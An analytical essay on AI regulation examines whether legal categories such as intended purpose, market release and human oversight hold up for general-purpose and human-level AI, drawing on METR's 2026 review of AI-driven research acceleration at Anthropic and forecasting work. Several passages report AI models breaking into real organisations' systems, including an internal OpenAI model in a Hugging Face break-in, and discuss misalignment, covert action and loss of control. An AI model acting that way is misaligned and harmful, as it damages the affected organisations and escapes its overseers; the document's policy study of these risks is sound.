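Narrow systems are a better target for regulation because they have more in common. Programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person, so one set of rules on fairness, notice and explanation can cover them. General-purpose models have no common function. The same model may discriminate when it screens tenants, produce unsuitable content when it writes children's stories, invent facts when it drafts contracts, or introduce insecure code when it debugs software. These uses share only the model itself, and the easiest things for a lawmaker to measure about a model are its size and the computing power used to train it. Rules based on those measures apply to many products but have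 little to do with the harm any one of them might cause.

General-purpose models are harder to evaluate than systems built for a single task. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 past loans, including who repaid. It trains a credit-scoring model on 80,000 of them and tests it on the other 20,000. The model would have approved 15,000 of the test loans, and 600 of those borrowers defaulted, so 4% of its approvals were mistakes. The bank can calculate the same figure separately for men and women, and an auditor with the same records will get the same answers. This works because the model has only one task and the bank can test it on the kind of loans it will be used to assess.

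Developers train a language model to predict missing or upcoming words, and they can test it on text held back from training. That test measures only how well the model predicts words, which is not what customers buy it for. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, often multiple-choice, and hope the scores carry over to real work. Wang and colleagues think the connection is often weak, partly because results depend heavily on how people prompt and adapt the model. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example.

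They conclude that testing a model before release is a poor basis for regulation, and criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. That conclusion seems too sweeping. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses the model, but evaluators can observe directly whether a model can break into a well-defended network. The bank could also give a language model its 20,000 loans, ask which borrowers would default and count the mistakes. But it could not produce one figure that covers everything else the model might be asked.

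General-purpose models also raise legal questions that seldom came up with narrow ones. A credit-scoring model cannot reproduce a novel, libel a politician, imitate someone's voice on the phone or help someone make a chemical weapon. Each of these belongs to a different body of law with its own specialists. Copyright lawyers argue about originality and fair use, while officials who guard against biological weapons act before anyone has proved a danger. Wang and colleagues warn against covering all of this with a single AI policy. This is a reason to avoid a single law for all AI more than a reason to abandon legal categories, because copyright and defamation law had categories for these disputes long before language models existed.

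The remaining difference is who makes the product. The developer of a narrow system often builds it together with the customer, and both know what it is for. A general-purpose model may pass from its maker to a company that adapts it, then to one that builds it into an application, and finally to a user. The law can handle many parties, but it usually limits liability to harms that a party could foresee, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Adapting a model also changes it, so a court may struggle to separate the original maker's contribution from everyone else's. Wang and colleagues still don't want to excuse the makers, who are few and powerful and keep control of the systems they release.

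### The model inside the product

A product can look narrow even when it is built on a general-purpose model. Suppose a police force buys a tool that only summarises witness statements, using a large language model. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that official guidance should class the tool as general-purpose AI. In their words, "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". They would say the same if the model performed only one step in a longer process, such as extracting details from a report for a narrow program to analyse.

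A preprint from July 2026 argues that building a narrow tool forces developers to do much of the safety work along the way. To train a program that predicts reoffending, they have to define the task, collect labelled cases and measure errors, and the errors will show whether the program treats one ethnic group worse than another. A general-purpose model needs only a prompt, so a police force can have a working tool without anyone doing this work.

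The output is also harder to judge. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. A model may describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and similar behaviour from another group as "distressed", a bias that counting errors would not reveal. If an officer asks the model for its reasons, it can give convincing ones that have little to do with how it reached the answer. To check a summary properly, the officer has to read the statements, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. Relins and Birks therefore recommend using narrow tools wherever they are sufficient, and pausing operational police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have ways of testing it on particular police tasks.

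The argument is much stronger for free text than for simpler outputs. If a police force uses a language model only to sort crime reports into burglary, fraud and assault, an evaluator can label a few thousand old reports and count the model's mistakes, as the bank did with its loans. The evaluator would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, but each test would produce an error rate. When a tool uses a general-purpose model, there is therefore good reason to ask for evidence that would have come automatically with a narrow tool, and that evidence may still be obtainable.

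Relins and Birks also raise a problem for any law that sorts uses by risk, which is that the stakes depend on who reads the output next. Summarising an incident report looks like routine office work, but the stakes rise when a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether somebody is in danger, even though the tool and its stated purpose are the same. And if every officer in a police force uses AI for minor paperwork, the combined effect on what the force knows may be greater than the effect of any single tool that regulators class as high-risk.

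### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues start from many of the same facts but conclude that regulators should mostly write rules about how people use the model and what happens as a result. They think the model itself is a poor target. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies equally to a statistical formula, a language model and a prejudiced manager, and it doesn't go out of date when developers invent a new kind of model.

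Rules about techniques are also easier to evade. The EU's legislation on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, producing commercially desirable traits in crops the legislation did not cover. According to Wang and colleagues, these crops may be at least as risky as the ones it did cover.

They would still allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, when rules about use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One of their examples is requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people who have not consented, because anyone can make such images cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to remove afterwards. The EU's new ban on systems that produce these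 images works in roughly this way, since providers can avoid the ban by building in adequate safeguards.

They also recommend looking beyond AI at the whole series of steps that leads to a harm. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon needs an idea, the genome of a pathogen, materials, a laboratory and a means of spreading the result. A language model can help with the early steps, but it cannot supply the laboratory, so governments can still screen orders for biological materials and license the people who handle them. Regulators should ask which of these obstacles a rule depends on and whether AI is removing it. For example, a rule that keeps dangerous methods out of scientific journals will achieve little once a model can work those methods out.

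### Harms that no single use explains

Regulation by use is hardest to defend when no particular use explains the harm. The Future of Life Institute pointed to research that had found anti-Muslim bias in a general-purpose system. Suppose a slight bias of this kind appears in news articles, teaching materials and customer-service chatbots, all produced with the same model. These uses are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and each company sees only its own product, where the bias may be too faint to notice. A law against discriminatory products could still apply, but hundreds of companies would each have to find and correct a fault that the model's maker could have fixed once, and they would probably miss much of the bias.

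The difficulty is more serious if one user among millions persuades a general assistant to help design a pathogen. That use is already a crime, but the company that offers the assistant never intended it. A rule about use would bind only someone determined to break it, and punishment comes too late once an epidemic has started. Wang and colleagues accept that catastrophic harm can justify rules for the model itself, comparing this to nuclear safety, where regulators control materials and facilities in advance. Their advice about screening biological materials would still help, so the model is not the only place to intervene.

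They also count loss of control over an advanced system as a catastrophic harm. A rule about use doesn't cover this, because nobody is using the system to do what causes the damage, and its developer may not even have released it. Theft of a model raises a similar problem, since the developer has to guard against it whatever the model is for. In both cases the duty has to fall on whoever builds or runs the model. These cases are a small share of what regulators deal with, but they include the harms that premise 2 is about.

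### How far the categories gave way

The "intended purpose" category was meant to match duties to risks, and reinterpreting it would not have made it do so for general-purpose systems. If such a system is treated as having no purpose, its maker has no duties. Treating it as having every purpose would require the maker to satisfy the high-risk rules for an endless list of uses that it cannot test.

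Amendment worked better. Legislators kept intended purpose in the Act for AI systems, where it still determines whether a program that ranks job applications is high-risk. Intended purpose broke down for general-purpose models because it could not determine their makers' duties, so legislators added a class of models whose duties don't depend on purpose. This change may be incomplete. If Relins and Birks are right, organisations that buy packaged tools still rely on checks that worked because the tools were narrow.

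Human-level ability played no part in this, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention people. Boine and Rolnick note that some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, had used "general-purpose AI" to mean AGI, and they warn against confusing the two. The number of uses a system has is what matters under the Act, and that is only loosely related to how capable the system is. GPT-4, the leading model when Parliament wrote its version of the rules, was far short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

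General-purpose models strained the categories years before human-level AI, and legislators wrote a chapter in response that would also cover a human-level model released in the EU. The drafting history therefore counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the categories work for narrow AI and break at human level.

Someone who thinks human-level AI would break the categories can reply that greater ability will strain the rules in a second way. The pathogen case gives this some support, because a model that knows little biology is no help to a would-be attacker, however many other things it can do. But the danger in that case depends on ability in biology, which may come well before human-level AI. Human level would be the turning point only if matching people across the full range of tasks created a danger that no single ability creates by itself.

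## Whether matching human ability must have extreme consequences

Billions of people have human-level intelligence, and hardly any of them could disrupt a whole society. If premise 2 is true and a machine with the same ability would have extreme consequences, the reason must be some way that software differs from people. The machine's owner can copy it, run it faster than a person thinks and keep it working all night. The copies could take over work in many occupations at once, and some could work on building better AI.

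### How many workers one model makes

Raising and educating one office worker takes about twenty years. Training a model is expensive, but the developer can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

A rough estimate with invented round numbers gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a developer trains a human-level model for 100 days on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one afterwards, so the same chips could produce 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 900 billion a day, if they ran as efficiently as before. They would run less efficiently because a model has to write its tokens one after another, so assume they produce a fifth as many, or 180 billion a day. If a day's office work takes a million tokens of reading, thinking and writing, the chips could do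 the work of 180,000 office workers.

The chips then do 180,000 person-days of work every day. Because they run 365 days a year and people work about 230, the developer has the equivalent of roughly 286,000 full-time employees. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second, it finishes a person's daily work in under three hours, so about 21,000 copies running at once can do all of it.

The least certain assumption is the million tokens. A system that rereads long files, checks its work and retries what failed might need a hundred times as many, which would shrink the workforce from the size of a city to about 2,900, the size of a mid-sized company. In either case, the developer can enlarge the workforce by buying chips or improving the software, and new copies need no training.

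How fast workers are matters separately from how many there are. Ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Cotra (2026) makes this point about research in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and doubts that any amount of hiring could match making a company's researchers ten times faster.

Copies also share their faults. If thousands of accountants misunderstand a new tax rule, they will make different mistakes and some of them will notice, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in every office at the same time.

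Spreadsheet programs also run day and night on a huge number of machines, yet they aren't considered a risk to civilisation. Copying matters more for human-level AI because the copies can do a wider range of work.

### When there is no next job

When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved to others. In their AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue. They call humans "a moving target" because, as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will switch to tasks that nobody has automated yet.

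That answer is stronger for narrow AI than for a system with no cognitive ability below the human level, because copies of such a system can do the new office tasks too. Retraining as a paralegal won't help an accountant if the same model takes over paralegal work that year. People would keep physical work, jobs in which customers want a human, and jobs that the law reserves for humans. They might also keep some work that AI does better, because while chips are scarce, owners will use them where they earn the most and hire people for the rest. That work may not pay a living wage.

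The political effects could be harder to undo than the economic ones. Governments and companies need staff, and staff can strike, resign, talk to journalists or refuse an order. An institution run by copies of an AI system is free of that check, and people who have lost their jobs have little to bargain with if they want to restore it. This comes close to what premise 2 means by "extreme". At least this one danger comes from matching people across the full range of work and not from any single ability, since a system that could only do accounts would replace only the accounts staff. But it develops slowly, because thousands of employers would have to switch to AI.

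### When AI does AI research

A faster mechanism, called recursive self-improvement, requires only one company to use the AI. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer can use it to build a better model, which then does the research for the next one. Whether this process speeds up or slows to a stop depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let E be the current research effort. A simple model of progress is

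growth rate of S = c × E × S^(−1/r)

where c is a constant. The last factor shrinks as S grows, because researchers use up the easy improvements first. The number r describes how generous the field is. Each time researchers double the total effort they have ever put in, S doubles r times.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the developer can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many researchers, so E grows in step with S. Putting S in place of E gives

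growth rate of S = c × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is less than 1, progress slows even though the AI is still improving itself. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months if r = 2, and 12, 24 and 48 months if r = 0.5.

Several things could stop the acceleration even when r is above 1. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. On that assumption, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises effort by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2, unless better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. The value of some ideas may be apparent only in very large training runs. Data can also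 run short. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some abilities may require data from interacting with people or the physical world, which takes time however fast the AI thinks. They add that researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to a breakthrough.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

There is now evidence about this feedback from inside one of the leading companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not try those models themselves.

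Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

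Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The published measure covers well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that the best models have nearly exhausted. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A sceptic who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic brought out its Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

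If the factor of two is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by far more than two, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps two to three times. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, so under the square-root assumption labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that the factor is about ten today, but is very uncertain.

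Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people judge their own speed badly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. Counting code is also unreliable. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

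METR's findings don't settle the value of r. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines what they imply for each step of the feedback loop. More capable models have supplied much more research labour than Davidson expected. But a doubling of speed is only weak evidence about whether a shortage of chips would hold back progress later. It counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster, but not against the more plausible view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson now thinks an explosion in capability is moderately more likely than he did before, but still calls one "far from inevitable".

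### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or at a constant growth rate, and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model, in which automation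 speeds up further automation, gives February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure.

The methods agree fairly well, but several of them use figures from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. In August the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecasts had hardly changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in early 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, put even odds on AGI by 2027, and that in August 2025 he put even odds on AGI by the end of 2029. Forecasts that move this far in both directions are a reason to prepare for AGI to arrive early, but a weak basis for a law that assumes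 it will.

These forecasts also don't fully support premise 2, because the feedback depends on skill at AI research. Hardly any adults can do AI research, so a system that matched the median adult at everything would not start the feedback, though one at expert level across most cognitive work probably would. A system could also become an excellent AI researcher while remaining poor at much else, and the feedback would then start before human-level AI existed.

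### Capability is not yet power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole case rests on confusing what a system can do with what people let it do. Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some items in it are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems. Others are ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, which a system can do only if someone provides the accounts, the laboratory and the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool under human oversight, however capable it becomes. Companies have commercial reasons not to release products they can't supervise, as self-driving cars have shown, and regulation can strengthen those reasons.

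For the same reason, they reject comparisons between AGI and the atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it changed the world at once, whereas a company's announcement of AGI comes with no such visible proof or immediate effect. They also don't expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the others, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models and the knowledge spreads quickly.

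This refutes the idea that intelligence produces catastrophe by itself, but it has three weaknesses as reassurance. The first is that the word "people" obscures how the decision is made. Thousands of companies and governments separately decide how much power to give AI, and each may fear losing to a rival that gives it more. A footnote to the essay excludes military AI, where that fear is strongest and commercial caution matters least.

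People also grant power by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. This happened because a set-up error had connected the models to the internet while their instructions said they were in a simulation.

The third weakness is the most serious for the distinction itself, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that can find unknown flaws in well-protected networks, as OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra potentially able to do, may obtain access that nobody gave it. What its surroundings allow then depends partly on what it can do. Stronger security can still contain such a system, but people decide what access it has only if engineers make that security work, and they may fail.

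Withdrawing power from AI may also be harder than granting it. A bank can hand its loan decisions to AI in a few months, but if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to make them, it would have to rebuild a department to take those decisions back.

### How quickly people adopt AI

If extreme consequences require AI to spread through the economy, the speed of adoption determines how much warning society gets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Businesses have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. The slowest sector holds back the rest. They note that even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged under 3% and was remarkable because it lasted.

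Spending on AI has still risen quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Customers do not pay that much for AI they never use, but a company can buy it for every employee long before reorganising its work around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to be slow.

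The best reply accepts their account of how past technologies spread but questions whether it applies to human-level AI. Those technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, redesign workflows and write software to fit them into each business. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, for example, whereas human-level AI could do much of this cognitive work itself. That would shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, though it would do less about those caused by law, habit, distrust or construction time.

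The argument from slow adoption mostly doesn't apply to the research feedback. An AI developer is the first to use its own product and doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to change. Its staff know the product better than anyone, and METR's study suggests that it can change how it works within a year. Slow adoption elsewhere would still delay the effects on everyone else, but by the time those effects arrived, the system people were adopting might be far more capable than the one they had prepared for.

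### Resilience, and a concession

In their longer 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. The main alternative is to restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce, and dangerous if they succeeded, because a few companies would control AI and one failure could affect everyone who relied on those companies.

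Resilience measures include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and giving defenders good tools. Software companies, for example, can use AI to find security holes in their own code before attackers do. Most of these measures would be worth having however AI turns out, which is a great advantage when experts disagree this much. They work less well against irreversible harms, or against shocks that come faster than institutions can recover. Premise 2 is about such harms, so resilience is an adequate response to it only if they are unlikely or build up slowly enough for people to intervene.

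Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, which might bring unbounded speed-ups in AI methods and some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow. They therefore want early warning systems for it. They deny that this possibility makes AGI a useful milestone, because AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it.

Anthropic now has such a warning system, and the company may already have crossed its threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR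 calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company has since crossed it. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a measure of self-improvement is more informative for officials than a declaration of AGI. It is also evidence against their expectation that this kind of feedback is a remote possibility.

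### Limited ability as a reason for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Its first claim is about ability, namely that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

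METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to go on, so they could test the company's reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

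Any part of the case that rests on limited ability gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on knowing where the limits are, which is becoming difficult. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities from the results. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly from background information about earlier models. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

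An argument that a system is safe because its abilities are limited will not apply to much more capable systems. This does not show that extreme consequences are necessary, because Anthropic could develop better safeguards or decline to build the systems until it has them. It also does not show that the danger begins at human-level ability, since a model could become good at escaping notice while still failing at things most adults find easy.

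### Three fallacies, tested on the systems of 2026

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2025 that AGI is a myth built on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become fully general, that a machine would develop aims and a will of its own as people do, and that enough intelligence brings almost unlimited power over the physical world. He thinks that once these assumptions are dropped, the risks that remain belong to particular applications, and existing bodies of law can handle them one by one.

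The criticism about generality has held up worst. A single model now drafts contracts, operates a computer, learns unfamiliar games and helps with AI research. Mueller is still right that no system is good at everything and that "general" has no agreed meaning, but the mechanisms described above don't require unlimited generality. A system needs only wide competence to replace labour, and only competence at AI research to produce the feedback.

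His warning against treating machines as people is still useful, but heeding it removes less of the danger than he supposes. In the incidents Anthropic described, the models had been told to break into computers, and nothing suggests that they needed a desire for freedom to do it. The organisations they broke into suffered the same intrusion whether or not the models had such a desire. A system can do great harm by pursuing an assigned goal in the wrong place or by the wrong means, which if anything makes the problem more ordinary and easier to believe in.

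Mueller's argument is strongest on power. AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings they maintain, with electricity they supply. Robots still fail at most household tasks, so they won't take over those jobs soon, and a model on a sealed computer could not do without those people however well it reasoned. But a system can affect all of society without being physically independent, because people carry out instructions they receive by computer every day, and many would not know or care whether a person had sent them. His argument refutes the prediction of an all-powerful machine but does little to rule out a slower loss of control as people come to depend on AI.

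### Three readings, three verdicts

Premise 2 is false if "necessarily" means that human-level ability alone guarantees extreme consequences. A system needs access, chips and people's cooperation to change anything, and its owner can withhold them. Skill at breaking into networks makes them harder to withhold, but not impossible. None of this evidence comes close to showing that a system that only matched people would be impossible to contain.

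The foreseeable-use reading is plausible but unproven, and how plausible it is depends on the threshold. A system that matched the median adult would give its owner a great deal of cheap labour, and the effects would spread as fast as the system was adopted. If the system matched experts, its owner would also have an obvious reason to set thousands of copies to work on AI research, as Anthropic already does with less capable systems. Nobody has established whether r is high enough for progress to accelerate once chips become scarce, or whether safeguards will improve as fast as the models do, and whether extreme consequences follow depends on both.

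The likelihood reading has the best support. Given METR's measurements, the forecasters' surprise and the growing difficulty of finding the models' limits, extreme consequences are too probable to dismiss, even if this evidence is given much less weight because of the redactions and how much the forecasts have changed. But much of that probability comes from abilities in AI research and computer security, which may arrive before human-level AI. Replacing labour across all occupations does depend on matching people broadly, but of the mechanisms considered, it would also give legislators the most time to respond.

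## Market release, human oversight and learning from accidents

Ordinary AI regulation is based on the assumptions that a product does little harm before its release, that a competent person can supervise it afterwards, and that lawmakers can study any accident and improve the rules. Premise 3 could be true of one of these assumptions and false of the others.

### Use before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Duties that begin only when a model is released would not have applied to that model.

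*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model can be more dangerous inside the company that made it than outside. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let the model read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Outsiders see much less of the model's behavior, because no users complain and no independent researchers test it. And if the company uses the model to build its successor, decisions that outsiders can't examine affect what the public gets later.

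OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. More recently, METR estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Two months is a short time for a regulator, but if AI has doubled the pace of research, that time now brings as much progress as four months did before.

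Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union", so it seems to cover an assistant that a developer gives its staff in Paris. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. But according to recital 97, an explanatory note that precedes the Act's articles, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This would cover most internal models, because a model must be built into a system with tools and access to computers to do much useful work.

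The same recital says the duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that tidies up the company's payroll software would be exempt. A model that designs the company's next commercial model is a harder case, since the company could argue that the model is not essential because it used to do this work without one. The Act separately exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption as not covering work on products. A developer that kept both the model and its output outside the EU would probably escape the Act altogether.

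Some duties already start before release. Providers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission reports that its AI Office has discussed compliance with them since 2025. But most of these providers have signed a code of practice under which the detailed report on a model is due only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper write that when a model stays inside the company, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

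Some American states have dealt with internal use more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require public reports only when a developer makes a model available to others. But large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

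Kwon and Casper find gaps in the California and New York laws. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The states receive summaries without the underlying test results, so they can't check whether the summaries are accurate. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to report. If a company assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day, the model may be far more capable by March even though no single change seemed large enough to report.

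A federal bill introduced in September 2025 has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but the ban that enforces its rules covers only release outside the company. Officials also couldn't request an internal model they didn't know about.

Legislators can address these problems with better amendments, without abandoning the existing categories. Laws use release as a proxy for the moment when a product can start to do harm, but they could use an earlier moment, such as the start of training or the first time a model gets access to the company's code. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). When a model moves from experiment into daily use with no clear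 starting point, regulators would need continuous reports instead of a single check. All of this applies to models well below human level, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Astra's release

No authority had to approve GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI gave it to business customers in September 2026, although OpenAI had classed the model as critical for cybersecurity. Greg Brockman said the US government had looked at Astra beforehand and not asked for changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because the release did not need the government's approval.

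The review took place under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order lets developers give federal agencies access to models that the National Security Agency selects for their hacking ability, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, section 3(c) rules out using the order to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The firm expects that companies may still face pressure to take part. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, also reported doubts in July about whether the scheme would really be voluntary. Even if such pressure makes every developer submit its models, officials can't refuse permission to release them.

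In the EU, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let evaluators demand the model's weights and as much access as the company's own employees have, and make the company switch off any logs that would record their tests. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

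The Next Web describes these as powers over models already on the market. That is mostly right, but the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds on first examination that the provider has infringed the Act. The Commission could therefore have stopped Astra from reaching European customers if it had found both. But Astra did not need the Commission's approval, as it would have under a licensing system. Under the AI Act, a release goes ahead unless officials object, so it also goes ahead if they have too few staff or know too little about the model to do so.

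### What a supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may trust its output too readily, a tendency called automation bias
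- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

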